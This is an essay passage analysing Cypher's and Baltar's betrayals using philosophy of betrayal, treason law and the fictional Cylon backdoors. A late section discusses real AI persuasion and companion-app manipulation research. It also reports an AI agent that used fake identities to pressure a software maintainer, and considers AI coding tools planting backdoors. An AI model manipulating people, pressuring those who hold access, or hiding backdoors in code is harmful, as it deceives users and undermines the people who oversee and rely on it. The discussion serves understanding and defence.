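The deal also has a more ordinary drawback. The steak in the restaurant tastes wonderful to Cypher because he remembers nine years of gruel. The actor he wants to become won't remember the gruel, so steak will be just another dinner to him.

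### How many people would choose the simulation

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions, and experimenters have since collected some. Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse the machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. He told American undergraduates to imagine they were already in it. Mr. Smith, a man in sunglasses, comes to the door and explains that somebody connected them by mistake. They can go back to their real lives, or stay and forget the conversation.

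Of the students told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the simulation. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay, as did half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. An attachment to the familiar explains this last result better than the idea that people mainly want either pleasure or reality.

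Dan Weijers (2014) gave students something close to Nozick's original question, and 84 percent refused to plug in. He then tried to remove the preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55 percent chose the machine.

The machinery itself also puts people off. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of participants would connect to an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill with similar effects. Eighty-nine percent would take a pill that improved their general functioning and left them in the world. The difference between the two pills suggests that contact with reality matters to many people, though less than the original thought experiment implies. Professional philosophers are more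 reluctant than the public. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 13 percent said they would enter the machine and 77 percent said they would not.

De Brigard's prison scenario is the closest match to Cypher's situation, because it offers a bad reality and a pleasant simulation. If those students are any guide, he is with the majority. But they were choosing to stay where they were, whereas Cypher has lived outside for nine years, so an attachment to the familiar should keep him on the ship. Small groups of students answering hypothetical questions also can't show how many desperate rebels would choose the simulation. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that only a freak would want what Cypher wants. Daniel Gilbert (2006), in *Stumbling on Happiness*, doubts that anyone can answer the question properly, since it requires imagining a future in which you don't know the thing you are now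 thinking about.

### The perfect Matrix

The films suggest that comfort might not have kept Cypher happy for long. Smith tells Morpheus during the interrogation that the machines designed the first Matrix as a perfect world in which nobody suffered. People would not accept it, and "entire crops were lost". Some of the machines thought they had lacked the programming language to describe a perfect world. Smith thinks instead that humans define their reality through misery and suffering, so their minds kept trying to wake up.

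Smith despises humans, and the first sequel undermines his theory. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, says that after the perfect version failed he built one based on the uglier parts of human history. That failed as well, so misery wasn't enough. The machines finally succeeded by giving people a choice, even one they were barely aware of, and about 99 percent then accepted the simulation. The machines never seem to have tried a perfect world that people could choose, though Cypher, who knows what the Matrix is and asks to go back, would have been an ideal test subject.

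Cypher asks to be "someone important" rather than to live in a perfect world, and he can be important only if other people are less so. In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), a later designer, the Analyst, builds his version of the Matrix around this kind of desire. He tells Neo that the worse he treats people, the more energy they produce, and that they stay in their pods without resisting. They yearn for what they don't have and dread losing what they do, a method he calls "desire and fear".

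Neo's life in that film is close to the one Cypher asked for. He is a rich and famous game designer who doesn't remember the war, but he is miserable. He sees a therapist, who is the Analyst in disguise, and takes blue pills that suppress his memories. His case isn't typical, because the Analyst deliberately keeps him near Trinity but apart from her. But if the Analyst is right about people in general, an actor with a career to lose would be easy to keep in the simulation, and comfort would have little to do with why he stayed.

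All of this is evidence of what the screenwriters found believable, and they needed a Matrix that looked like 1999. It still helps distinguish a life good enough that nobody leaves it from the blissful life Cypher imagines over dinner, which he treats as the same thing.

### Wanting the steak and killing for it

The teacher in Scientific American's *Cypher's Choice* gets plenty of raised hands and some smirks when he offers his students Cypher's deal "minus the betraying-your-buddies part". The experiments leave out the betrayal too. Nozick lets everyone else plug in, so nobody has to stay unplugged to look after others, and Weijers told his students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know what makes a life go well for the person living it. But we don't know whether the 87 percent who would rather stay in the machine than go to prison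 would also kill someone to get back in.

A variation on Pryor's $10 offer is closer to Cypher's case. For students who wouldn't much mind being secretly mocked in exchange for the money, Pryor makes the terms worse. In the harshest version, you get the money, somebody tortures your mother, and you never find out. People who turn that down needn't have any view about simulations or the value of truth. They don't want their mother tortured, and forgetting about it would not help her. Cypher's amnesia would likewise spare him the memory of Apoc and Switch, but they would still be dead.

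## How Baltar's affair opened the defence network

Unlike Cypher, who settles his terms over one dinner with someone he knows is an enemy, Baltar never negotiates a deal. Over almost two years, he gives Number Six information and access during an affair that, Moore writes in his series guide, Baltar saw as the perfect relationship. By the time she tells him she is a Cylon, the fleet has installed her software and the attack is hours away.

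### The approach and the exchange

Six knows that Baltar enjoys pursuing women, so she lets him come to her. Her cover story, a job with a company she doesn't name, explains her technical knowledge, her curiosity about military systems and her wish to keep the affair quiet. Anyone suspicious of her would probably take her for a dishonest contractor.

Moore doesn't say whether her technical ideas or Baltar's classified information came first. But once Baltar had taken credit for her ideas at the Defence Ministry, he had a strong reason not to ask where they came from, because reporting her would have meant admitting that his latest successes were somebody else's.

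Six also influences the ministry through Baltar, a famous scientist who already believed it should use more computer networking. In Moore's account, she encourages him to push the ministry further than it had been prepared to go. This may have mattered as much as any secret he gave her, because ships that can't exchange data are hard to attack electronically, however much an enemy knows about them.

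In the miniseries, Baltar makes the two concessions to his lover that decide the battle. He gives her access to the defence mainframe, the fleet's high-security central computer. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Defense Mainframe*, this gave her the fleet's communications frequencies, its deployment schedules and every database. He also lets her help write the Command Navigation Program, the software he is developing for the fleet.

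### The Command Navigation Program

Baltar starts work on the program about two years before the attack and continues for roughly the whole affair. Six joins him as a contractor at the ministry, and according to Battlestar Wiki she fixes over half of his algorithms. As she does so, she adds the backdoors. The ministry then distributes the program in a software upgrade, which puts it in the navigation computers of almost every battlestar, in the newer fighters and in some civilian ships.

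In the earlier war, the Cylons had to find flaws in a human computer, force their way in and infect it with a virus. Battlestar Wiki's *Command Navigation Program* contrasts this with Six's backdoors, which let the Cylons shut down a ship by sending a command from a distance.

The mainframe showed the Cylons where the battlestars were, and the backdoors let them disable the ships instead of having to fight them. Without the mainframe, they might have spent some time finding the fleet, which would have given the survivors a chance to work out what was wrong with the software.

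During the attack, the *Galactica*'s communications officer, Anastasia Dualla, hears that equipment is malfunctioning throughout the fleet. One battlestar loses all power before the Cylons destroy it. By the time the pilot Kara Thrace gets a briefing, the fleet has lost a quarter of its 120 battlestars. *The Plan*, a later television film, shows the Cylons disabling an entire battle group above Caprica, the planet where Baltar lives, and leaving its ships adrift.

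One man's help could do this much damage because nearly the whole fleet ran the same program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Six has an even chance of getting a backdoor into any program she works on. If all 120 battlestars run that program, the Cylons have a one in two chance of being able to switch off every ship. Now suppose the ministry had ordered twelve programs from separate teams, each for ten ships, and that Six had the same independent chance with each. She would have needed someone like Baltar on each of the other eleven teams. On average she would still disable 60 ships, but the chance of disabling all 120 would be (1/2)^12, or one in 4,096.

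### Why the *Galactica* survived

The *Galactica* had received the program, but its crew had never loaded it into the navigation computer. The ship's computers were also not connected to one another, because its commanders had never allowed a network aboard. Shortly before the attack, Commander William Adama refused education secretary Laura Roslin's request to install one for students who would visit the ship once it became a museum.

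These two precautions guard against different attacks. The *Galactica* isn't running the program, so it has no backdoor for the Cylons to use. A virus in one of its computers couldn't spread to the others, which was the danger in the last war, because they aren't connected. The modern fighters that the Cylons easily switched off also came from the *Galactica*, but they had received the upgrade.

Nobody explains why the crew had not loaded the program. Adama's dislike of networks may have been a factor, but the ship may also have been a low priority because it was about to be retired. Luck saved another battlestar, the *Pegasus*, which was in dock with its computers switched off when the attack began. Baltar later reaches the *Galactica* as a refugee and has an officer, Felix Gaeta, delete the program's source code from the ship's computers. The crew also returns surviving fighters and civilian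 ships to older software.

Baltar had thought the old restrictions were a waste of time and wanted instead to build computers so good that the Cylons couldn't infiltrate them. His view has some merit even after the attack, because the Cylons got in through a person. If the ministry had vetted its contractors and had other programmers read their code, it might have kept the benefits of networking without losing the fleet.

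A computer that nobody can break into from outside is still open to whoever builds it, so Baltar's plan needed him to be trustworthy as well as clever. The old rules were based on the expectation that the enemy would eventually get into some computer, and they limited what could happen next. They therefore gave some protection even when the weak point was the fleet's most celebrated programmer.

### What Baltar knew

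Baltar knows he is committing a serious crime. Giving an outsider access to the mainframe is treason, which carries the death penalty. A recap of the miniseries, in episode captions held by the University of Auckland, includes the line "Do you have any idea what they'll do to me if they find out?" When Six tells him the truth, he denies any involvement and reaches for the phone to call his lawyer. She tells him not to worry, because in a few hours nobody will be left to charge him.

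Battlestar Wiki notes that a flashback in the last episode shows Baltar giving her access deliberately. He expected her to pass what she found to her employers, who he thought would use it to outbid their competitors. He was therefore a witting collaborator in corporate espionage but an unwitting one in the Cylon attack.

Baltar did not know that Six was a Cylon, that she had put backdoors in his program, or that anyone was planning a war. It is hard to blame him for not guessing that she was a Cylon, because no Cylon had shown itself for forty years and the ones people remembered were made of metal.

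Baltar is much easier to blame for learning so little about the woman she claimed to be. He apparently never found out which company employed her, and in a flashback in the last episode he tells her that he has forgotten her name.

Baltar misses at least one fairly plain hint. Not long before the attack, he boasts to Six about the program's success and says her part in it should help her get more government work. She replies that this wasn't why she helped him. If she doesn't want contracts, her cover story no longer explains what she is doing there. According to Battlestar Wiki's summary, she then leaves to meet someone else, and the next morning she finds him in bed with another woman.

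If her story had been true, the most obvious harm would have been unfair competition for contracts. But Baltar would still have given the colonies' military secrets to a private company, which might have guarded them badly or sold them. He took that risk on behalf of several billion people, apparently without giving it much thought.

### What Six offered besides sex

Sex can't be the whole reason Baltar gave Six access to the defence mainframe, because other women would have slept with him without asking for that. Moore describes him as able to choose among any number of eager women, and Six leaves him free to see them.

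Much of what Six gives him is harder to find. Baltar specialised in theoretical physics because the restrictions on computing left him little else to do, but he loved computer science. He wanted to build a true artificial intelligence that would solve humanity's great problems under his control. He despised the Cylons as the work of inferior minds. Six shares his interest in artificial intelligence, talks with him about the nature of man and machine, and brings him ideas good enough to impress the ministry. She is probably a better artificial intelligence than any he hoped to build, and his contempt for the Cylons would have made that harder for him to notice.

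She also appeals to his vanity. Moore says that becoming a keeper of secrets flattered Baltar's already impressive ego. He could win little admiration for secrets nobody knew he had, so her wish to see what he could see gave him an unusually good chance to impress someone. Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Analysis* says that until the last episode, viewers had reason to think he gave her access mainly to show off how much the defence establishment trusted him.

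Baltar's liking for the forbidden makes Six's cover story more attractive to him than it should be. As a young academic, he lost a university post over an encounter with a dean's wife and daughter, but he moved to another university, so breaking rules had done him little harm. When Six tells him that their affair is probably illegal, he finds it exciting. A careful official would have left, and she would have lost only an evening. Her remark therefore works as a test of whether he is worth more of her time, although the guide doesn't say that she intended it as one.

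Baltar also shares his generation's impatience with the security rules that came out of the war, which ended before he was born. Someone who thinks a rule is obsolete can break it and feel that he is merely ahead of everyone else. Six only has to encourage this view and let him believe that he will be proved right.

This is as close as Baltar comes to acting from conviction, and it complicates the picture of him as purely selfish. It still isn't an ideological motive as defined earlier, because he doesn't think the Cylons are right or want them to win, and he expects better computers to defeat them. An enemy can evidently use a belief that is hostile to its own cause if the belief leads someone to give it access.

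Six also gives Baltar ideas, company and praise throughout their affair, so he never has to trust a promise of later reward like Smith's. That is why she can recruit a rich celebrity who already has nearly everything.

### Where the guide and the series disagree

Moore dated his guide nine days after the first night of the miniseries aired. Its biography of Baltar mentions neither the Command Navigation Program nor the backdoors. Viewers had just seen both, so Moore seems to have chosen to describe the man and leave the plot to the scripts. Other details changed as the series went on.

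| | The guide (2003) | The broadcast series |
|---|---|---|
| Baltar's childhood | He grows up on the colony of Sagittarian, where his family owns a vast farming business. | He grows up on Aerilon, and at ten he teaches himself to speak without its accent. |
| Six's technical help | She gives him ideas from her company's research. | She fixes over half of his program and hides backdoors in it. |
| What he gives her | Access to classified information on defence systems. | Access to the whole defence mainframe. |
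| What he wants from her | An affair that asks for no commitment. | In the last episode, a lasting relationship. |

The two versions of Baltar's childhood are more alike than they seem, because in both he hates the farm and wants to be somebody else. In the guide, he cries as a small boy because his boots are stuck in cow dung, and in the broadcast version he changes his voice so that people will think he comes from the richer Caprica. Either boy might grow up to need a lot of admiration.

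The last row matters more. The guide's Baltar avoids emotional commitment at all costs and gives up secrets in a relationship he finds convenient. The Baltar of the final episode wants Six to stay. In that episode's flashbacks, she has also found a good home for his difficult father, which seems to move him more than sex with her does. He appears more calculating than before, since he plans the disclosure and knows that a company will benefit, but also more in love. *Miniseries, Analysis* similarly attributes the betrayal to lust, "or perhaps love".

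Both versions fit the desire motive. Baltar's reason is easier to sympathise with in the later one, but he is no more careful about whom he is helping.

### What the affair did to Six

The guide's biography of Six is a single phrase, "The Woman as Machine". Elsewhere in the guide, Moore gives her a driving need to find love in a man who is one of the worst human prospects for it. He asks how she could tell whether her feelings for Baltar are love or a digital copy of it, and then how anyone could know.

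Six's religion helps explain how she can feel such a need and still help kill billions of people. An article hosted by NYU describes her as pious. Moore describes the Cylons' God as valuing love above all else, and the Cylons think it right to destroy those who oppose love. Six is therefore working for a cause, and she gets what she needs from Baltar, who has none. The operation needed both a selfish person and an ideological one, although much of the argument over which makes a more plausible collaborator treats them as alternatives.

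Her behaviour on the day of the attack suggests some real attachment to Baltar. With her mission finished, he is of no further use to her, yet when the blast reaches his house, she shields him with her body and dies. This is a smaller sacrifice than it would be for a human being, because she expects to wake up in a new body, but she could still have let him die. She also tells him the truth before the bombs fall, which gains the Cylons nothing and gives him a little time in which he could have warned somebody.

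Two years of closeness to Baltar do not lead her to protect anyone else. In a market on Caprica shortly before the attack, she asks to hold a baby, wonders at how its neck supports its head, and then breaks its neck. Fans have argued about whether she does so out of cruelty, curiosity or an odd sort of mercy, but on any of these readings she does not think a stranger's child is worth keeping alive.

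After she wakes in a new body, the other Cylons treat her as a hero and name her Caprica Six. But she comes to regret what she did, and has visions of Baltar, who argues with her. She kills one Cylon to save a member of the human resistance, and she and another persuade their people to seek peace.

The Cylons find the surviving humans on the planet New Caprica and occupy it. Six hopes the two peoples can live together, but when she objects to her fellow Cylons' demand for the execution of about 200 people, one of them shoots her in the head. Her attachment to Baltar does seem to change how the Cylons treat humanity, but only after they have killed nearly everyone.

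The series reuses the idea with other copies of Six. One, Gina Inviere, lives aboard the *Pegasus* and has a romance with its commander, Admiral Helena Cain. She obtains the ship's administrator codes from another officer, who trusts her, and uses them to disable the *Pegasus* during a battle. She then gets a gun but hesitates to shoot Cain, and the officer knocks her out. Another copy, Shelly Godfrey, tries to discredit Baltar with a forged photograph that is suspiciously easy to expose. *The Plan* hints that she was too fond of him to do the job properly.

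Six has to learn Baltar's moods, share his interests and spend two years making him happy, and a Cylon who does this convincingly may come to care about him. A spy service would treat such attachment as a danger to the agent's loyalty. In Gina's case, the Cylons lose a prisoner and perhaps a chance to kill an admiral because of it.

Even sincere feelings on Six's part should not be much comfort to Baltar, because she can love him and use him in the same week. If he had somehow confirmed that she was sincere, he would have learned nothing about the backdoors and would probably have trusted her more. The plan also did not depend on her feeling anything. Baltar responded to what she said and did, and he would presumably have responded the same way to a machine that behaved like her but had no inner life.

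### Whether a real machine could do it

No existing machine could carry out Six's whole operation. Baltar can't tell her body from a human woman's, and she keeps up the part for almost two years, through dinners, arguments and sex. But much of what wins him over is conversation, attention and help with his work, which software can already supply.

In text, programs can also pass for people, at least briefly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold simultaneous five-minute conversations with a person and a program, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. These conversations were much shorter than an affair, and the participants could not ask to meet.

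A program may not need to pass for human to be loved. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model whose warm manner many users liked, with GPT-5. Some users, all of whom knew they were talking to software, said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again to paying customers. Their attachment led them to act on the model's behalf, though only by complaining to OpenAI, which is legal and free.

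Experiments on attachment have given less dramatic results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They randomly assigned participants to a text version or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them dependent, or lonely and dependent people may have used it more.

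Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, sometimes deliberately play on these feelings. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 occasions when a user said goodbye to such an app. In roughly two out of five, the app responded with emotional pressure, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased further conversation by up to 14 times.

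The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger, and found that enjoyment had little to do with it, so it differs from Six's hold on Baltar even though the two sound similar. Someone who stays for a few more messages because a chatbot annoyed them is in a very different state from someone who would commit treason for it.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the right instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. These methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less.

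The last finding seems to count against the *Battlestar Galactica* plot, in which Six succeeds by tailoring herself to one man. But the models knew only a few facts about each person and had one conversation to use them in, while Six had two years with Baltar and could see what worked. The experiments don't show how much a model could gain from that kind of knowledge.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are better evidence for the present question than a change of opinion, because the donors gave something up. But the result is only relative to canvassers, so the donations may still have been small.

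AI systems have also pressured people who control access. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who did not give in.

None of this evidence shows an insider giving up critical access out of attachment. The lonely users in the companion studies weren't guarding anything, and the donors broke no law, while Baltar risked execution. Multiplying the share of people who feel attached to a chatbot by some measure of how persuasive chatbots are would not give the chance of another Baltar, because people who would give a charity a few dollars after a good argument may be unmoved by a request for the password to a power station.

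A direct test would be difficult. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and a company could in principle give employees a friendly chatbot and have it ask for something forbidden six months later. But researchers would have to deliberately make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and then exploit that dependence. Few ethics boards would allow this, so the first good evidence may have to come from a real case.

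Six also got into the fleet by fixing Baltar's code, a concession that depended less on love than his first. Programmers now accept code from AI systems every working day. If one of those systems tried to plant a backdoor, it could do so without an affair, by being useful to someone who was busy and happy to take the credit. To stop it, someone else would have to read the code before it was installed, and nothing in the series suggests that anyone at the ministry read Six's.

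## What makes each man a traitor

Cypher knows he is helping the machines, while Baltar doesn't learn that he has helped them until the morning of the attack. Baltar does far more damage, but Cypher is the clearer traitor under most accounts of betrayal. Under some, Baltar doesn't become a traitor until well into the series.

### Betrayal and trust

In *Why Betrayal?*, the first chapter of *On Betrayal*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2017) defines betrayal by the kind of relationship it damages. He calls relations between family and friends thick, along with those in larger groups modelled on them, such as a religious community or a nation. Relations between strangers are thin. Two people on a beach who take turns watching each other's belongings have thin trust, while a couple who have promised to care for each other in sickness and in health have thick trust. Margalit thinks betrayal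 can occur only in thick relations, so by his standard a stranger who steals your bag is not a traitor.

Cypher easily qualifies as a traitor, since he shares a small ship with the people he betrays. Baltar is a harder case. He has many lovers but hardly any friends, and nearly all of the several billion colonists are strangers to him. Margalit could reply that they are his fellow citizens, but the restriction that excludes strangers is doubtful anyway. The reviewer of his book for The New York Review of Books argues that people can betray strangers too, citing the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain abandoned the Czechs to Nazi Germany. Ashenden and Hess (2022), in *Think and thin*, also object to the terms "thick" and "thin", and find the political theorist Judith Shklar's account cleaner.

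Shklar discusses betrayal in "The Ambiguities of Betrayal", a chapter of *Ordinary Vices* (1984). *The Sense and Sensibility of Betrayal* (Jackson, 2000) quotes her description of a betrayer as someone who has "intentionally convinced another person of his future loyalty and then deliberately rejected him". Cypher fits this well, because he keeps standing watch and joining missions while he negotiates with Smith. The description fits Baltar less well, because he never decides to reject the colonies.

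Jackson complains that Shklar also applies the word to cases such as a marriage in which one partner outgrows the other. His own account starts from trust, which means giving someone discretion over something you value and expecting them to look after it. They violate your trust only if you had good reason to give it, they accepted it, and the harm came from their own choice or neglect.

Jackson then distinguishes two ways of violating trust. A person *betrays* trust by using the relationship to get something else, and *abandons* it by ceasing to take care, out of selfishness, laziness or indifference. His example of abandonment is Willoughby in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who courts Marianne Dashwood, comes to love her, and then leaves her to marry a rich woman. Although Marianne nearly dies, Willoughby had not been plotting against her.

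Baltar's carelessness with the colonies' secrets looks much more like abandonment, and Six is the one who betrays, since she cultivates his trust to get into the mainframe. Jackson adds that people who abandon a trust deceive themselves more easily, because they never had to admit to a plan. Willoughby blames his circumstances and his wife. When Baltar learns what Six has done, he insists that he had nothing to do with it. Six tells him he has "an amazing capacity for self-deception", in dialogue from the miniseries that the philosopher J. Robert Loftis quotes in *What a Strange Little Man*.

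Leaving a group differs from betraying it. The New York Review of Books mentions Rousseau's view that citizens may leave a republic at any time, except when it is in danger. Zion is at war, so Rousseau might have condemned Cypher even if he had only asked to go home. But leaving would only have deprived Cypher's friends of one person's help, whereas he sacrifices their lives to get out.

### The law of treason

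Treason is the crime of betraying one's state. The US Constitution limits it to making war on the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act. Margalit sees this as a deliberate attempt to soften an older, feudal idea of treason.

The Supreme Court explained the part played by intent in *Cramer v. United States* (1945). Anthony Cramer, a German-born American, met an old friend, Werner Thiel, whom a German submarine had landed in 1942 as a saboteur. FBI agents watched Cramer drink and talk with Thiel in New York, and a jury convicted him of treason. The Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four, because the agents had not seen him give the enemy any real help. (Two agents watching Cypher's dinner with Smith would have had the same trouble, since they would have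 seen a man eating a steak.)

According to the Court, a traitor must both help the enemy and "intend to betray his country by means of the act". Someone who hopes the enemy wins but does nothing about it is not a traitor. Neither is a worker whose strike at a weapons factory helps the enemy, unless he strikes in order to betray his country.

Intent in this sense is different from motive. Cypher doesn't care about the machines' cause, but he intends them to get the Zion codes through Morpheus because his reward depends on it. The Court also let juries assume that people intend the results that someone with their knowledge would reasonably expect from their actions. That makes Cypher's case worse and Baltar's better, since a person who knew only what Baltar knew would have expected a rigged contract, not a war. The law of the Twelve Colonies seems stricter, because it treats giving an outsider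 access to the mainframe as treason in itself. An American prosecutor would probably have to charge Baltar with disclosing secrets instead.

### Being to blame for not knowing

Ignorance is *culpable* when the person is to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. He is clearly to blame for not reading them. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the blindness, since he was trying to help when he gave the oxygen.

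Baltar fails to find out who employs Six, much as the doctor fails to read the journals. He has less excuse, because learning the truth could have ended the affair and his access to her ideas, while the doctor gains little by staying ignorant.

If Baltar had asked for the name of her company and called it, he would probably have learned that she didn't work there, unless the Cylons had set up a false employer. That would have been reason enough to keep her out of the mainframe, even if he didn't know she was a Cylon.

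Baltar is to blame for a reckless breach of security, but calling him guilty of genocide would go too far. A night watchman who lends his girlfriend the keys without asking why she wants them has done something seriously wrong. If she turns out to be a terrorist, people will hold him partly responsible for the deaths, but they will still distinguish him from a watchman who knew her plans.

### Four conditions

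These accounts suggest four things to check in a suspected traitor:

- *He held a trust.* Someone gave him access or responsibility, and he accepted it. This comes from Jackson, and it avoids having to decide how thick the relationship was.
- *He knew the beneficiary.* The law asks for this when it requires adherence to an enemy.
- *He foresaw the harm.* Shklar's word "deliberately" and the Court's test of intent both point to this.
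- *He took a reward.* None of the definitions requires one. It helps to separate a selfish traitor from one who acts out of belief.

| | Cypher | Baltar before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Held a trust | Yes. The crew leave their bodies in his care. | Yes. The ministry gives him its secrets. |
| Knew the beneficiary | Yes. He bargains with Smith in person. | No. He thinks he is helping a company. |
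| Foresaw the harm | Yes. He kills some of the crew himself and knows what the codes are for. | Only a little. He expects an unfair advantage in bidding. |
| Took a reward | Yes, though he dies before he gets more than a dinner. | Yes. He gets the affair, the ideas and the credit. |

Cypher meets all four conditions. Baltar clearly meets only those about trust and reward, which describe a corrupt official better than a traitor.

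Taking a reward may even make a traitor less bad. As The New York Review of Books reports, Margalit thinks Judas would have been worse if he had betrayed Jesus out of conviction instead of for silver. Someone who betrays a cause for money can still value the cause, but a convert to the other side denies its worth. On this view, Cypher is a lesser traitor than a rebel who agreed with Smith that humanity is a disease. This ranking is open to doubt because a believer might kill only the people whose deaths served the cause, while Cypher kills Apoc and Switch without any practical need.

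### Whether an unwitting helper is a collaborator

Someone could fairly object that Baltar was not a collaborator before the attack, because Six deceived him, used him and destroyed his world along with everyone else's. It seems unfair to use the same word for Cypher and the victim of a fraud.

The victims' feelings don't settle whether Baltar betrayed them. A colonist who learned about the mainframe would certainly feel betrayed, whatever Baltar knew, and Hamblet says in *On Betrayal*, a review of Margalit's book, that people generally define betrayal from the victim's point of view. But a patient's family may feel betrayed by a surgeon who did everything right, and Jackson wrote his article partly to distinguish such cases from real betrayals.

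"Collaborator", in the wide sense that includes people who help an enemy unknowingly, leaves open how much a person is to blame. That sense is useful because an enemy can benefit from people who don't know they are helping it. If the Colonies had questioned every scientist in the ministry about his loyalty, Baltar would have passed, since he despised the Cylons. They would have caught him if they had looked for people who had given an outsider their access.

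The objection is still right about blame. During the affair, Baltar is a collaborator only in the sense that the Cylons get in through him. He does nothing that makes him a traitor until after the colonies have fallen.

### Harder cases after the attack

Baltar reaches the *Galactica* knowing what Six did and how, so ignorance no longer excuses him in the same way. He also has a secret to protect, and a vision of Six that nobody else can see keeps reminding him of it.

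In the second part of the miniseries, the vision points out a Cylon device in the ship's command centre. Baltar recognises it because Six had one like it, but he can't say so without exposing himself. He picks Aaron Doral, a civilian who has had access to the room, and falsely tells the ship's second-in-command that a test has shown Doral to be a Cylon. The crew leave Doral behind on a space station, and the final scene reveals that he really is a Cylon. Baltar was willing to ruin a man he had no good evidence against because he feared discovery. That was vile but not treason, and by luck it hurt the enemy.

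By "Flesh and Bone", in the first season, Baltar has built a working test for Cylons. It shows that Sharon Valerii, a pilot on the *Galactica* who believes she is human, is a Cylon. Baltar tells her she has passed. As Loftis recounts, the imaginary Six has just suggested that Sharon's Cylon side might break his neck if he exposed her. Fear explains why he lies to her, but he could have told Commander Adama once she left the laboratory. He says nothing, and at the end of the season she shoots Adama in the chest.

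This is the first time Baltar knowingly protects an enemy agent from the people who trust him to find her, and all he gains is his own safety. He doesn't know what she will do, but a Cylon with access to warplanes and a loaded pistol is an obvious danger.

Baltar's later betrayal, giving a Cylon a nuclear warhead, is worse. In "Bastille Day", he tells Adama that he needs the warhead to build his Cylon detector, a lie that Loftis says he tells to please the Six in his head. In the second-season episode "Epiphanies", he sends it to Gina, the Six he rescued from imprisonment and torture on the *Pegasus*, through a peace movement she has joined. He is infatuated with her, so desire is again his motive, but he knows she is a Cylon and no longer has the partial excuse of being deceived about a lover's identity.

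In "Lay Down Your Burdens, Part 2", Gina detonates the bomb and destroys *Cloud Nine*, a luxury liner. Baltar may not have expected this, but he could have foreseen that a nuclear warhead would probably be used to do harm. Nobody could reasonably have expected that a year later a Cylon fleet one light-year away would pick up the flash and follow it to New Caprica, the planet where most of the survivors have settled. By then Baltar is president, having won the election by promising to settle there. Adama had urged him to find out how the bomb got aboard, but he had refused. In Loftis's reading, he refused because he knew an investigation would lead to him.

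Baltar held a position of trust, knew Gina was a Cylon, and should have foreseen that people would die. A prosecutor might still have to argue about intent, since he wanted Gina's gratitude and not humanity's defeat. But Cypher didn't want to defeat humanity for its own sake either. The Jerusalem Post's *Duplicity and treachery* reports Margalit's remark that a single act of treason makes someone a traitor, much as one murder makes someone a murderer. If so, Baltar is a traitor by "Epiphanies" at the latest.

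The Cylons reach New Caprica at the end of the episode in which the bomb goes off. The warships in orbit flee, and Baltar surrenders. He knows who benefits, can expect people to suffer, and keeps his life and his title, so he meets all four conditions. Yet it is hard to see what else he should have done with a town full of civilians and no fleet. The conditions don't include whether the person had a decent alternative. Jackson does consider this, and blames Willoughby partly because nobody forced his choice. Baltar is surely afraid for himself, but surrender also saves lives, so his motive doesn't make much difference to whether he was right.

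Baltar's conduct during the occupation is more doubtful. The New York Review of Books describes how Margalit judges Marshal Pétain, who headed France's collaborationist government in the Second World War and claimed to have spared his country something worse. About 77,000 French Jews died and some 270,000 survived, a higher survival rate than in countries that resisted more. Margalit hesitates, but decides against Pétain for siding with a regime that denied a shared humanity and for debasing what the French had stood for. Baltar has no programme like Pétain's, and he tries to persuade the Cylons to leave. But he stays on as a figurehead, which lets them govern through a president the humans elected.

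Public opinion is a poor guide to who is a traitor in such cases. The Christian Century notes that most French people approved of Pétain at first and called him a traitor once Germany was losing. Similarly, Baltar's voters chose New Caprica and later blamed him for it.

In "Precipice", early in the third season, the Cylons demand that he sign an order to execute about 200 people. One of them holds a gun to his head and he signs. He knows exactly what the paper is for, and he signs to stay alive. Common-law courts have traditionally refused to accept a threat of death as a defence to murder, on the view that a person should die before killing the innocent. But Baltar's refusal might have saved nobody, because the Cylons had the prisoners and could have shot them without his signature. (Human resistance fighters rescue them in the next episode.)

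Mrovlje (2023), in *The Ambiguity of Betrayal*, criticises societies recovering from violence for dividing their past into heroes and traitors, often assuming that betrayal is "an intentional, willful act". Baltar's signature is intentional but hardly willing, so it seems fairer to call it cowardice than treason.

### The trial

After the humans escape from New Caprica, Baltar lives for a time aboard a Cylon ship. The crew of the *Galactica* later capture him and put him on trial for his conduct during the occupation. In "Crossroads, Part 2", the last episode of the third season, his former aide Felix Gaeta, who has already stabbed him in the neck, falsely testifies that Baltar signed the death list willingly.

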